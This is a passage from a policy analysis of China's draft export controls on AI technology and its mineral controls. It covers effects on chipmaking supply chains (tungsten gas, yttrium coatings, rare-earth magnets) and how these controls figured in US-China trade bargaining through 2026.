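MOFCOM's first reason for listing AI is safety. It argues that terrorists, criminals or other hostile groups could use AI that writes malicious code to attack infrastructure, defence systems and government networks. Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026) reports the ministry's view that the controls would keep AI technologies "safe and controllable". A ministry spokesperson called the revision routine and said it targeted no country.

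The concern about hacking is credible. By July 2026, Z.ai's GLM 5.2 was almost as good as Anthropic's Mythos model at finding software flaws, according to RANE. The US Commerce Department had acted on a similar concern in June by having Anthropic bar foreign nationals from Mythos 5 and another powerful model, Fable 5. The department later lifted the restriction.

But the draft does little to keep dangerous general-purpose models away from foreign hackers. Hackers could use a restricted model through its API without a licence, although the developer could watch for misuse and close their accounts. Developers lose that control when they publish a model's weights, yet new releases of weights get automatic licences. The draft deals with hacking mainly through narrower entries, which prohibit exports of malware technology and restrict exports of AI that helps find software flaws. It is unclear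 how these entries would apply to a general-purpose model that can both write malware and find flaws.

Other commentators see the list as a response to foreign restrictions or as a bargaining tool. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told Chan that it could be a response to Western rules on who may supply key technologies. 荣 describes export control lists as bargaining chips for China in international negotiations over AI governance. Wendy Cutler, a former US trade negotiator, took the draft as a sign that the trade truce was fragile and warned that Washington might retaliate, according to China Money Network.

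The timing fits the bargaining theory. MOFCOM published the draft 25 days before its suspension of the October 2025 rare-earth package was due to end, while the two governments were negotiating over what would follow. A draft is useful in such talks because the ministry can soften, delay or abandon it without repealing a rule. But the two countries had also just agreed to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, so the timing fits a safety measure equally well. The generous exemptions count somewhat against the bargaining theory, since they give American negotiators little to ask for.

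A third explanation, which covers more of the list, is that China wants to keep foreign buyers from taking over technologies that its companies have spent heavily to develop. Chip designs, cluster software and solar cells are such technologies, but they have little to do with AI misuse, and most are not things the United States urgently needs from China. In Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), Cui Fan, the professor who had commented on TikTok in 2020, said that the catalogue helps to prevent advanced technologies from being "cherry-picked" by foreigners. A rule with that purpose would let Chinese companies sell AI services worldwide but not the underlying technology, which is largely what the draft does.

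### Does AI technology give China supplier leverage?

Chinese models are popular abroad, including in the United States. They have gained ground since early 2025 because of lower prices and improving capabilities, according to AsiaOne. In October 2025, Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said the company relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen models for its customer service agent.

China could not exploit this apparent dependence as it has exploited dependence on magnets. A carmaker uses up its magnets and has to buy more, so a cutoff can stop a factory within weeks. But a company that has downloaded a model's weights can copy them, adapt them and run them for as long as it likes, and Chinese officials cannot take them back.

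China could withhold the next model instead. American companies would keep the models they had while competitors moved on to better ones, and the loss would grow with each new generation. The loss would also depend on the alternatives. The strongest closed models are American, and other developers publish open models too. Switching to a closed American model would usually raise costs, and most companies that had built products around a Chinese model would need some months of engineering work to test and adapt them again.

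Customers who use Chinese models through an API are more exposed, because the developer can cut them off immediately. China could act faster here than in any other part of the AI trade, yet the draft leaves API access outside the controls. Beijing could find another legal basis for a cutoff, but developers would lose revenue immediately, and their customers could send the same requests to a competitor.

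AI models do badly on Fishman's tests for a chokepoint. China's market share is far below 90%, buyers have substitutes, and a refusal to sell would hurt China as well. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* notes that downloadable weights have helped to drive the adoption of Chinese models abroad. Beijing would give up much of that advantage if it stopped open releases. A threat to withhold Chinese models would also have little force against the US government, which is already trying to do without them. The No Adversarial AI Act, introduced in Congress in 2025, would bar most federal use of Chinese models, and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for leading American open models.

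A country with fewer alternatives, such as a Gulf or Southeast Asian state that could not get enough American chips, might buy a complete Chinese computing centre with more than 10,000 accelerators. Under the draft, the Chinese seller would need a licence for the technology that makes those accelerators work together. The buyer would also depend on Chinese engineers for upgrades and repairs, which China could later refuse.

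China is also offering such countries an incentive. The spokesperson promised easier technology exports among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China has promoted as a way for members to build up their AI capabilities, share technology and write rules together. China can offer this to governments that a compute-supplier club leaves out, but it gives the club's own members, which already make better chips, much less reason to change their policies.

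China's power is greatest over its own companies. The TikTok and Manus cases show that Beijing can stop American buyers from acquiring a particular algorithm or company, and the new catalogue would let it intervene sooner. But an American company that fails to buy one Chinese developer can hire engineers, build its own product or buy a different company. Investors and founders can also set up abroad before they develop any technology in China that the catalogue would cover.

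## Which parts of AI hardware depend on Chinese materials?

AI hardware depends on Chinese materials mainly through the factories that make it. A finished processor contains very little that China controls. But its maker needs tungsten to connect the transistors, yttrium to protect the etching machines, and rare-earth magnets to move the wafer. How quickly a cutoff would hurt depends on where the material goes:

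- Some of it ends up inside the product, such as the gallium in a laser. Every new product needs some, but often only a fraction of a gram.
- Factories use some of it up, such as the gas that deposits tungsten. They buy it continuously and have to stop when stocks run out.
- Some of it sits in the machines, such as the magnets in a lithography machine. Installed machines keep their magnets, so a cutoff delays new machines and spare parts.

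The table's 99% share for rare earths is the consultancy CRU's estimate for heavy rare-earth separation, as reported in 王 (2026), *比中国贵125倍！欧洲日本百万美元难买氧化钇*, an article for the Chinese news site Guancha. The shares for tungsten, fluorspar and indium are rounded USGS estimates.

| Material | Main use | Exposure | China's share | Possible substitutes | Signs of shortage in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
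| Tungsten | Gas that forms metal contacts in chips | Used up | About 80% of mining | Molybdenum, in some layers | Gas price tripled in a year |
| Fluorspar | Acids and gases for etching and cleaning | Used up | About 60% of mining | Ore from other countries, fertilizer by-products | Acid prices rising |
| Yttrium | Coatings in etching machines | Machine parts | 99% of separation | Aluminium oxide, which wears faster | Price about 125 times China's |
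| Dysprosium, terbium | Heat-resistant magnets | Machine parts | 99% of separation | Magnets with less of them, cooler motors | Prices about 20 and 8 times China's |
| Gallium | Lasers and power chips | Inside | 99% of primary production | Silicon or silicon carbide in power supplies | Price about 12 times China's |
| Indium | Lasers for optical links | Inside | About 70% of refining | Copper cable over short distances | American complaints of shortages |
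| Germanium | Core of optical fibre | Inside | Over 90% of refining capacity | Fibre with a pure silica core | Chinese exports still falling |

### Chemicals that factories use up

Chipmakers connect a transistor to the wiring above it by etching a narrow hole and filling it with metal, often tungsten. The tungsten arrives as a gas, tungsten hexafluoride, which reacts on the hot wafer and leaves solid tungsten in the hole.

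By June 2026, the price of this gas had tripled in a year to more than $251 per kilogram (Ma, 2026, *Do China's export curbs on tungsten threaten Japan's AI chip supply chain?*). Two major Japanese producers were planning to suspend production in July as their stocks ran down, and had warned customers including Samsung. Japan's tungsten imports from China in April were half their 2025 monthly average. Rising demand for chips also pushed up the price, so China's controls explain only part of the increase.

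Chipmakers can easily afford the higher price of tungsten hexafluoride, but they cannot finish a wafer without it. If a wafer took 50 grams of the gas (an invented figure), the gas would cost about $13, while an advanced wafer sells for more than $10,000. South Korean companies also make the gas, but they too have relied on Chinese tungsten. Some chipmakers are switching to molybdenum for certain layers, which requires new equipment and months of testing. China also controls exports of some molybdenum products, but its share of world mining is smaller for molybdenum than for tungsten.

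Chip factories also use large amounts of hydrofluoric acid, made from the mineral fluorspar, to clean and etch wafers. They can't store much of it, because it is highly corrosive and has to stay extremely pure. *Hydrofluoric Acid Prices Climb* (Zafar, 2026) attributes recent price rises to demand for AI chips and strained supply, and reports that analysts expect pressure from chip packaging through 2027. None of China's mineral controls of 2023–25 covers fluorspar. If China added it, buyers could get ore from Mexico, Mongolia and South Africa, but they would also need enough plants to make sufficiently pure acid from it.

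### Magnets in chipmaking machines

A lithography machine has to move a wafer quickly under the light and position it to within a few nanometres. Its moving stages use rare-earth magnets because they produce a lot of force for their weight. The robots that carry wafers between machines also contain these magnets, as do many of the vacuum pumps.

Toolmakers use small amounts of magnets compared with carmakers. ASML sells a few hundred lithography machines a year. If 400 machines each contained a ton of magnets (again an invented figure), the total would be 400 tons, or about 7% of what China exported in August 2025 alone. Toolmakers could pay far more than carmakers for that amount. But they need magnets of a particular shape and grade, and would have to test any replacement before using it in a machine worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

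Losing magnets would affect chip output much more slowly than losing tungsten gas. Suppose a chipmaker has 100 etching machines and plans to add 20 this year. If a magnet shortage holds up all 20, output stays flat instead of growing by a fifth. If the chipmaker runs out of tungsten gas, it can't use any of its 100 machines to make chips that need the gas. Delayed expansion still matters for AI because demand for chips is growing fast. A magnet shortage would also disrupt repairs, since a failed pump needs a new motor or a spare from stock.

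In October 2025, after China announced the wider rare-earth package, ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said "We have inventory, we have alternatives", according to Sterling and Vifflin of Reuters. He also warned that trade had to keep flowing over the next three years. In Tom's Hardware's *ASML is prepared for China's rare-earth export controls* (2025), he says ASML has enough stock for "the next couple of months" and that it buys early because its machines take so long to build. But CTech's *ASML warns of delays as China restricts rare earth exports*, citing Bloomberg, reports that ASML expected shipment delays of several weeks.

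Both accounts could be right, since a company can have enough material for the machines it is building and still expect delays while it applies for licences. Dassen also had reason to reassure the investors he was speaking to. China then suspended the package, so ASML never had to rely on its stocks as he described.

ASML may be at less risk than Japanese toolmakers for now. China's exports of rare earths and related products to Japan were down 43.8% year on year as of June 2026, while those to the Netherlands were up 121.4%, according to TrendForce's *China Rare-Earth Curbs Send Japan Dysprosium Imports Down 82% in 1H26* (2026). Some observers think China is protecting a trade relationship that brings it chipmaking equipment. The Dutch figure could also include material that traders resell elsewhere in Europe.

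Japan's magnet makers have struggled. The country imported 13 tons of dysprosium in the first half of 2026, 82% less than in the first half of 2024, and none in four of the six months. Proterial, one of its largest magnet makers, obtained licences for some shipments up to November 2025 but no new ones by July 2026. Many Japanese companies were using up their inventories to keep supplying customers.

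### A small supplier to ASML

A toolmaker's own stocks of materials do not help if one of its suppliers has to close. In July 2026 China added 14 European companies to its export control list, including Sindlhauser Materials, a small German company that makes precision parts and coatings. Sindlhauser is an important supplier to ASML, according to Nieuws.nl's *EU onderhandelt met China over ASML-toeleverancier* (2026). By October it was at risk of going out of business within months, and the European Union (EU) was negotiating to get it off the list (Tom's Hardware's *EU negotiates sanction swap with China to rescue critical ASML supplier*).

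Sindlhauser bought almost all its rare earths from China and had done little to find other suppliers, Bloomberg's sources said. The German and Bavarian governments helped it look for alternatives, and it considered recycling material it already had. ASML can plan years ahead and pay for stockpiles, but a small coating company has less money to tie up in metal it may not need. Some officials believed that China had learned of Sindlhauser's role from export licence applications, in which it asks foreign companies for information about their customers and photographs of the final product.

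### The yttrium shortage

Yttrium has been the chip industry's most serious shortage since China began requiring export licences for it in April 2025. An etching machine carves patterns into a wafer with plasma, an electrically charged gas that often contains fluorine. The plasma also erodes the inside of the machine, and loose particles can land on the wafer and ruin chips. Toolmakers therefore coat some parts with yttrium oxide or a related compound, which the plasma erodes only slowly.

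Yttrium is used in coatings inside the chipmaking machines rather than in the chips, and these coatings wear out sooner than magnets. Factories regularly replace or recoat the worn parts, so they need yttrium even when they buy no new machines. If yttrium runs short, a factory can leave parts in longer and accept more defects, or go back to aluminium oxide coatings and change parts more often. Richard Thurston, the head of Great Lakes Semiconductor, told Reuters in November 2025 that shortages would lengthen production times, raise costs and make equipment less efficient, but that immediate shutdowns were unlikely. Another industry source rated the severity of the shortage "9 out of 10".

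The table shows the price of a kilogram of yttrium oxide. The figures for January 2025 and February 2026 are calculated from percentage increases that Jackson and colleagues and, later, Lampert, Chen and colleagues reported for Reuters. The October 2026 figures come from Наумова's *FT* (2026), which summarizes a Financial Times report.

| Date | Outside China | In China |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | about $6 | about $6 |
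| November 2025 | $270 | about $7 |
| February 2026 | about $430 | not reported |
| October 2026 | $1,150–1,175 | $9 |

Prices inside and outside China were about the same before the controls. The Chinese price has since risen by half, while buyers elsewhere pay almost 200 times as much as before. As with germanium, the export restrictions are the likely cause of the gap.

American buyers lost most of their yttrium supply as soon as the controls began. China exported 333 tons of yttrium products to the United States in the eight months before the controls and 17 tons in the eight months after, according to Lampert and colleagues. China then sent about 60 tons of yttrium oxide in March 2026, none in May or June, and some again in July, 王 reports. Some Chinese suppliers with licences were still reluctant to ship because they feared a buyer might resell the material to a restricted user.

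China's exports of yttrium oxide to Japan fell from 887 tons in the first nine months of 2025 to 18 tons in the same months of 2026. Japan's total imports fell by about 70% to 294 tons, so imports from other countries rose from roughly 100 tons to 276. The increase replaced only about a fifth of the lost Chinese supply. Some of these imports probably came from China originally, since almost no one else separated heavy rare earths. Ramón Barúa, who heads the mining company Aclara, thinks the yttrium still on the market outside China is probably stock from before the controls.

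It is unclear how much of that stock is left. In November 2025, six industry sources gave Reuters estimates ranging from one to 12 months of consumption, and one trader's stocks had fallen from 200 tons to five. In October 2026, the Financial Times reported that Japan's stocks would last only a few months. According to EconoTimes' *China Defends Japan Export Curbs Amid Yttrium Shortage Warning* (2026), Japanese officials and trading executives warned that shortages could disrupt chip, car and defence production within months. Japan's industry minister denied that supplies were about to run out. The Japanese government keeps the size of its rare-metal reserves secret, so outsiders cannot check either account.

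Companies that process yttrium ran short first. By February 2026 two North American coating companies had paused production, and one was turning away smaller and foreign customers to save material for engine makers. In August the Japanese company Mitsui Kinzoku, which makes coating materials for chipmaking equipment, said it had too little yttrium left to export its products. It was considering closing the sales office it had opened in China in April.

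The shortage had not stopped chip production by November 2026, when the Japanese memory maker Kioxia said its output was unaffected. AGC, which coats parts for chipmaking machines, had also avoided disruption as of August but was looking for materials from outside China. Each company between the trader and the chip factory holds some stock, so the factory may not notice a shortage until many months after it begins. This makes it hard to tell whether chipmakers have adapted or are still using up old stock.

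### The finished chip and the data centre

AI processors are mostly silicon, with copper wiring and small amounts of other metals. Chipmakers deposit some of these metals from sputtering targets, mainly copper, tantalum and titanium rather than the seven rare earths that China controls. The newest designs also use thin layers of silicon-germanium, which the manufacturer mostly etches away. Three layers on a full-size wafer, each ten nanometres thick and 30% germanium, contain about four milligrams of germanium. A million wafers would need about four kilograms, plus whatever the process wastes.

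American chipmakers were running low on scandium in February 2026. The world produces only several tens of tons a year, and stocks would last months rather than years, according to Dylan Patel, head of the research firm SemiAnalysis. One American official told Lampert and colleagues that China seemed to be targeting the chip industry specifically. But the chips most at risk were those in 5G phones and base stations, so the shortage does not directly threaten AI processors.

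The circuit board around a processor is more vulnerable to Chinese export controls. It contains many ceramic capacitors, which smooth the power supply, and their makers add small amounts of dysprosium, yttrium or holmium to make the ceramic last. According to Tech Policy Press, a single plant in Wuxi, near Shanghai, refines much of the world's dysprosium. Capacitor makers could change the ceramic's composition, but they would then have to prove that the new parts survive years of heat in a server.

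Data centres also use gallium nitride chips to convert power. A layer five micrometres thick on a 200-millimetre wafer contains only about 0.8 grams of gallium. Even if the manufacturer wasted nine-tenths of the metal, a million wafers would require about eight tons, less than half of what American industry uses in a year. Silicon power chips could do the same work, but less efficiently.

Optical links, which carry data between racks as light, would be harder to do without. Copper cables can replace them over a few metres, but not across a large data centre. Lasers for short links often use gallium arsenide, and those for longer or faster links use indium phosphide. China requires export licences for some indium products. In May 2026 the White House listed indium, yttrium, scandium and neodymium as minerals whose shortages China had agreed to address, according to *From Industrial Policy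 to Coercion*.

The glass fibres need much less. Germanium in the core keeps the light from escaping, but a kilometre of fibre takes well under a gram, so a million kilometres would take less than a ton. Fibre with a pure silica core avoids germanium but costs more. Long links also use erbium to amplify the signal. Erbium's price in Europe rose by 50% between early June and early August 2026, TrendForce reports. There was no new cutoff, but buyers stockpiled because they feared that China would tighten its restrictions when the trade truce ended.

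Hard disks and cooling fans also contain magnets, but they are poor targets for China's present controls. A disk drive needs at most a few tens of grams of neodymium magnet. Because the drive runs fairly cool, the magnet needs little or no dysprosium, which can keep it outside the April 2025 controls. Fan makers can often use cheaper iron-based magnets, and data centres can replace disks with flash memory at a higher price.

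### Would a cutoff stop AI chip production?

*From Industrial Policy to Coercion* calls heavy rare earths indispensable to AI data-centre hardware and argues that most of their major uses have no commercial substitute. This is roughly true of yttrium coatings and the best magnets, at least in the short term. Even so, production might not stop soon after a cutoff, because the industry could use stocks, recycled material and parts that wear out sooner.

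TSMC expected China's rare-earth export restrictions to have little short-term effect. In October 2025 its co-chief operating officer, Cliff Hou, said that TSMC had one to two years of rare-earth supply but would need time to move away from Chinese sources, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC says China's rare-earth export restrictions will have limited short-term impact*. Wccftech, drawing on the same Digitimes report, instead reports Hou as saying that TSMC's suppliers hold sufficient stock. If the suppliers hold the stock, TSMC does not control how they use it or whom they serve first. The Deep Dive's *Is TSMC’s Rare Earth Supply Really About To Run Out?* (2025) found no official filing that confirmed a social media claim from that autumn that TSMC had only 30 days of rare earths left.

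Stockpiling yttrium would cost little relative to chip sales. The United States imported about 470 tons of yttrium products in 2024 for all purposes. If all of it had been oxide, two years' supply would cost less than $9 million at the current Chinese price, and one year's supply would cost about $540 million at the current European price. The higher figure is still less than 0.1% of annual world chip sales, and chipmakers need only part of the yttrium.

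Chipmakers' behavior in other shortages fits this argument. When the war in the Middle East disrupted helium supplies in 2026, they worried more about stopping production than about cost, according to Wang's *Chipmakers race to secure helium as tensions disrupt supply*. TechInsights' *The Iran War’s Helium disconnect* notes that supply managers in the chip industry have prevented real shortages in past disasters. Pao's *US, Japan race to secure chip-grade minerals as China curbs exports* (2026) reports that in September 2026 American and British chipmakers could still get enough critical minerals, though with more paperwork and at higher prices.

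Helium comes from several countries, so a higher offer can attract supply from elsewhere. But if China separates 99% of heavy rare earths and refuses to export them, a higher offer mostly takes existing stock from other buyers. Chipmakers could outbid makers of ceramics and lamps for yttrium, but jet engine makers need it just as badly and can also pay. Export licensing has also made stockpiling harder.

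The experience since April 2025 therefore shows only that chip production can continue for at least a year and a half under restricted supply, with some licences, some resale and large initial stocks. Chipmakers have not yet faced a complete cutoff with stocks already low, as they seem to be in Japan. In that case, small coating companies and gas makers would probably stop first, and factories would then lose output as spare parts ran out. If tungsten exports stopped at the same time, production could fall sooner, because chipmakers use tungsten-based gas every day and would have less time to adapt. New factories would be affected before existing ones, since each new machine needs a full set of coated parts and magnets, while an old one needs only replacements.

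## What have the controls won from other governments?

Since April 2025, China's mineral controls have helped it get several US measures suspended or removed, most of them introduced after the trade war began. The main US restrictions on AI chips remain, and the United States added new ones in November 2026. China has also put pressure on Japan and the Netherlands, with mixed results.

### Magnets for software, April to July 2025

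By mid-April 2025 the United States was charging tariffs of 145% on most Chinese goods, and China was charging 125% on American ones. On 12 May, in Geneva, both sides cut their rates by 115 percentage points for 90 days. China also agreed to suspend or remove the non-tariff countermeasures it had taken since 2 April.

The Geneva statement did not mention rare earths. Because the April controls applied to every country, MOFCOM could treat them as ordinary regulation that the agreement did not cover. Magnet exports kept falling in May.

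Washington answered by restricting sales to China of electronic design automation (EDA) software, which engineers use to lay out a chip and check that it will work. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens dominate the market. Synopsys received a letter from the Commerce Department on 29 May ordering the restrictions (Synopsys, 2025). Trivium China's *US lifts ban on EDA software sales to China* (2025) describes the restrictions as a response to slow rare-earth approvals, which American officials thought violated the spirit of the Geneva deal.

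The software restrictions stayed in place immediately after negotiators met in London in June. On 27 June MOFCOM released details of a framework under which China would review and approve export applications and the United States would cancel restrictive measures, according to Caixin's *US Lifts Export Ban on Chip Design Software to China* (2025). The Commerce Department withdrew its letter to Synopsys on 2 July. The department gave no public reason, but TechSpot's *US lifts chip design software export ban to China* also describes the change as part of an exchange for easier rare-earth exports.

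China's magnet exports more than doubled between May and June, before American officials released the software. This sequence suggests that Washington withheld the software until China began granting licences. Each side gave up something it had been withholding for only a few weeks. But China kept its licensing system, so it could slow exports again, while its chip designers regained only the software they had been able to buy in May.

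In August the United States and China extended the tariff pause by 90 days. The White House's *Joint Statement on U.S.-China Economic and Trade Meeting in Stockholm* (2025) repeated China's Geneva promise on non-tariff countermeasures, but again left unclear whether that promise covered the April controls.

### The affiliates rule and the one-year truce

On 29 September 2025 the US Commerce Department announced the affiliates rule, which extended its export restrictions on listed companies to any business in which they owned at least 50%. Until then, a listed company could often keep buying American technology through a subsidiary with a different name. The rule newly restricted about 20,000 Chinese firms, according to Caixin's *Export Rule That Roped in 20,000 Chinese Firms* (2025).

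China announced its October package ten days later and presented it partly as a response to the rule. Officials could hardly have drafted the six announcements in that time, since some give the dimensions of individual kilns and tanks. They had probably prepared much of the package earlier and used the American rule as the occasion to publish it. Trump then threatened an additional 100% tariff from 1 November.

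Negotiators settled the outline of a truce in Kuala Lumpur in late October, and the two presidents confirmed it in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. The two governments issued no joint text, according to Morrison Foerster's *United States and China Reach Trade Agreement*, so each published its own version. The table compares the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) with MOFCOM's account in Xinhua's *China unveils outcomes of China-U.S. economic, trade talks in Kuala Lumpur* (2025).

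| Subject | Washington's account | Beijing's account |
|---|---|---|
| October package | China suspends it worldwide | China suspends it for a year and will "study and refine specific plans" |
| Older mineral controls | China issues general licences, which amounts to removing controls imposed since 2023 | Not mentioned |
| Affiliates rule | The United States suspends it for a year | The same, paired with the October package |
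| Tariffs linked to fentanyl | The United States removes 10 percentage points, and China restricts drug chemicals | The United States cancels the 10% "fentanyl tariffs", and the two sides cooperate against drugs |
| Farm goods | China buys 12 million tons of soybeans by the end of 2025 and 25 million in each of the next three years | Consensus on expanding trade, with no amounts |
| Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker | China lets its Chinese plants resume exports | Consensus on "individual cases involving relevant enterprises" |

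The two accounts agree on the central exchange, in which each side suspended its newest export control for a year. They differ most on the older mineral controls, and Beijing's account fits later events better. MOFCOM approved some general licences for rare earths in December 2025, but American buyers went without Chinese gallium metal for another year, and the April controls are still in force.

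MOFCOM called the American suspension an important step and said the two sides would discuss what to do when the year ended, according to Xinhua's *China says U.S. pause on 50-percent ownership rule is important step* (2025). China did not get the rule repealed. In November 2026 the Commerce Department extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) leaves the rule's text unchanged and keeps the public comments on it for future rulemaking. China's suspension of the October package also ends on 10 January 2027, so both sets of controls will return at about the same time if neither government acts.

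### One promise, three summits

The White House has announced Chinese promises on minerals after three summits, each time in weaker terms. In November 2025 it said China would "effectively eliminate" its current and proposed controls. After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) said only that China would address American concerns about shortages of rare earths and other critical minerals, and about restrictions on rare-earth processing equipment and technology. After Xi visited Washington in September, the White House said the two sides were still working to return shipments to "appropriate levels", according to the Associated Press's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

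MOFCOM's summary of the May summit did not mention rare earths. Aaj TV's *White House gets small rare earth win* (2026), a Reuters report, concludes that Washington had tacitly accepted the licensing system as permanent. By then carmakers and electronics companies were getting licences, while companies in sectors with possible military uses still faced delays. China's list of eight results from the September summit also leaves out rare earths (Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026)).

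American officials had no agreed tonnage or deadline to hold China to, so China could offer to relieve the same shortage at one meeting after another, and the officials had to keep asking. The same White House documents do give specific figures for what China would buy, including 200 Boeing aircraft and at least $17 billion of farm goods a year.

The omission from Beijing's summaries may also have helped the talks. Cory Combs of Trivium China told Reuters that the difference between the two governments' accounts was "not ideal, but fine", because each could present the result to its own public. An explicit promise to supply American companies would have been awkward for MOFCOM, which maintains that its controls target no country.

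On 9 November 2026 China extended its side of the truce by two months. Reuters' *China Extends US Trade Truce by Two Months* (2026) lists what the extension covers besides minerals and the 16 American entities on the restricted list:

- a 24% tariff on American goods stays suspended, while a 10% tariff remains;
- measures against 11 American companies on the unreliable entity list stay suspended;
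- American-linked ships remain free of special port fees, and an investigation into shipping and shipbuilding stays on hold;
- sanctions on five American-linked units of the South Korean shipbuilder Hanwha Ocean stay suspended.

China also warned that it would adjust its tariff countermeasures in light of what Washington did next on tariffs. American courts had struck down the tariffs that Trump imposed under an emergency powers law, and the administration planned to replace them under Section 301 of the US Trade Act, which covers unfair trade practices.

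Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to draw up an action plan for stable relations, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved, Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, told Ng that farm trade was easier to advance than either of those issues.

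### Nvidia's H20 and H200

The H20 is an AI chip that Nvidia designed to stay within the American limits on sales to China. On 9 April 2025, five days after China introduced its April controls, the Commerce Department told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 there. In July the department agreed to grant licences. Nvidia later agreed to give the US government 15% of the revenue from those sales.

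American officials gave conflicting accounts of the reversal. In June Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told senators there was no exchange of chips for rare earths. In July he described the H20 as a bargaining chip the United States had used in Geneva and London, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it was part of the deal over magnets. Lutnick's second reason was that selling China weaker chips would keep its developers dependent on American technology. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had been lobbying Trump with much the same argument.

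The mineral controls probably helped China get the H20, since two cabinet members later linked the chip's sale to the talks. But they had a reason to present the sale as a trade, because critics in Congress were accusing them of giving away a security control. The sale also doesn't look like a concession China fought hard to win, because within weeks Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about possible security flaws in the H20 and discouraged Chinese companies from buying it.

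Allowing sales of the H200 was a bigger concession. The chip has more than six times the H20's processing power on the measure used in American export rules, which had kept it out of China. On 8 December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell it to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue. He did not include Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. In January 2026 the Commerce Department replaced its presumption of refusal with case-by-case review, and capped Nvidia's total shipments to China at half of what it sold in the United States.

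The evidence linking the H200 decision to China's mineral controls is weak. A firm link would be the best evidence that minerals can loosen the chip controls themselves, because the decision went further than restoring what China could buy before April 2025. But Trump announced it more than a month after the truce, and neither government's account of the truce included it. China offered no new mineral concession in return, and its officials at first held up purchases of the chip. Nvidia's lobbying, the revenue for the US government and the administration's wish to compete with Huawei are enough to explain the decision. China's ability to end the truce may still have made Washington more willing to please Beijing, but nothing in the public record shows this.

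### New chip controls during a summit

On 19 November 2026, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, a new American rule on AI chips took effect. It deals with remote access, in which a Chinese company rents computing power from a data centre abroad instead of importing chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes three main changes:

1. Exporters need a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, or in other countries under an American arms embargo.
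2. Exporters need a licence to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, because of the risk that buyers will pass them on. Transactions for qualifying American-headquartered companies are exempt but need reporting. The rule also restores earlier licence requirements for several other groups of countries.
3. Chip factories and packaging companies have fewer ways to show that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer is not a restricted AI chip.

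Suppose a German company runs a data centre near Frankfurt and rents much of it to a Chinese AI developer. The company's chip supplier now needs an American licence because the developer is Chinese, even though the chips never go to China. A Malaysian company would need a licence for its chips even if all its customers were Malaysian.

The Commerce Department said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. Bessent, who runs the Treasury, has also led the trade talks with China, so the administration cannot have overlooked the effect on the truce. It still issued the rule seven weeks before the October package was due to return.

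Domestic politics probably explain the timing. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal that led Huang to resign from Nvidia over an alleged relationship with a Chinese spy. Morrison Foerster mentions worldwide attention to chip smuggling and predictions of intense congressional oversight.

*From Industrial Policy to Coercion* credits China's 2025 restrictions with winning lower tariffs, a halt to new American technology restrictions and the rollback of some old ones. The November rule shows that the halt did not last. Officials had known about remote access for years, so China's leverage may have delayed such a rule, but it did not stop Washington once domestic political pressure grew. At about the time of the summit, China approved its first shipment of gallium metal to the United States in more than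 three years, so it did not immediately respond to the rule by tightening every control.

### Pressure on Japan

In November 2025 Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could create a situation in which Japanese forces might act. China demanded that she withdraw the remark. She refused, and early in 2026 China banned dual-use exports for the Japanese military and cut off gallium and germanium.

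Shortages of dysprosium and yttrium have hurt Japanese companies badly, but China has not gotten what it asked for. Takaichi's party won a large majority in the February 2026 election. China listed another 40 Japanese entities in June, which it would have had little reason to do if the first measures had worked.

China may also have wanted to discourage other governments from speaking about Taiwan. They saw what happened to Japan after the remark, and some may now say less. Such caution is hard to confirm or rule out because it leaves few traces. The Japanese case also provides little evidence about chip controls, because China's public demand was about Taiwan, not about buying more chipmaking equipment from Japan.

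### The Nexperia dispute

With the Netherlands, China used its control over a factory rather than a mineral. Nexperia makes simple chips that carmakers use in large numbers. It is based in Nijmegen but belongs to the Chinese company Wingtech, which the United States put on its export blacklist in December 2024. The affiliates rule would therefore have applied to Nexperia.

On 30 September 2025, a day after the American announcement, the Dutch government used a 1952 emergency law to give itself the power to block Nexperia's decisions. It said it feared the company's technology and production would leave Europe. An Amsterdam court suspended Nexperia's Chinese chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, within days. On 4 October MOFCOM barred the company's Chinese operations from exporting.

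Nexperia makes most of its wafers in Europe but sends about 70% of its chips to China for packaging. Carmakers began to run short of chips within weeks, and Honda cut production in North America. After the Busan truce, China started to allow exports for civilian use, and on 19 November the Dutch government suspended its order.

China thus got the order suspended in seven weeks, but the court kept Zhang suspended and in February 2026 ordered an investigation into how the company had been run. The Dutch most likely retreated because of the threat to car factories, but Washington's suspension of the affiliates rule had also made Nexperia's Chinese ownership less of a risk to the company.

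The White House listed the resumption of Nexperia's exports among China's promises to the United States, so a dispute between China and a Dutch regulator became part of a bargain to which the Netherlands was not a party. The Dutch controls on lithography machines stayed in place throughout.

### The June 2026 trade figures

Customs data also indicate whom China was favouring. China Daily's *Rules-based critical mineral export oversight enhanced* (2026), citing a report by a university in Beijing, gives China's June exports of rare earths and related products to its three largest markets. The June 2025 figures are calculated from the percentage changes.

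| Destination | June 2025 (tons) | June 2026 (tons) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | about 3,300 | 1,700 | −49% |
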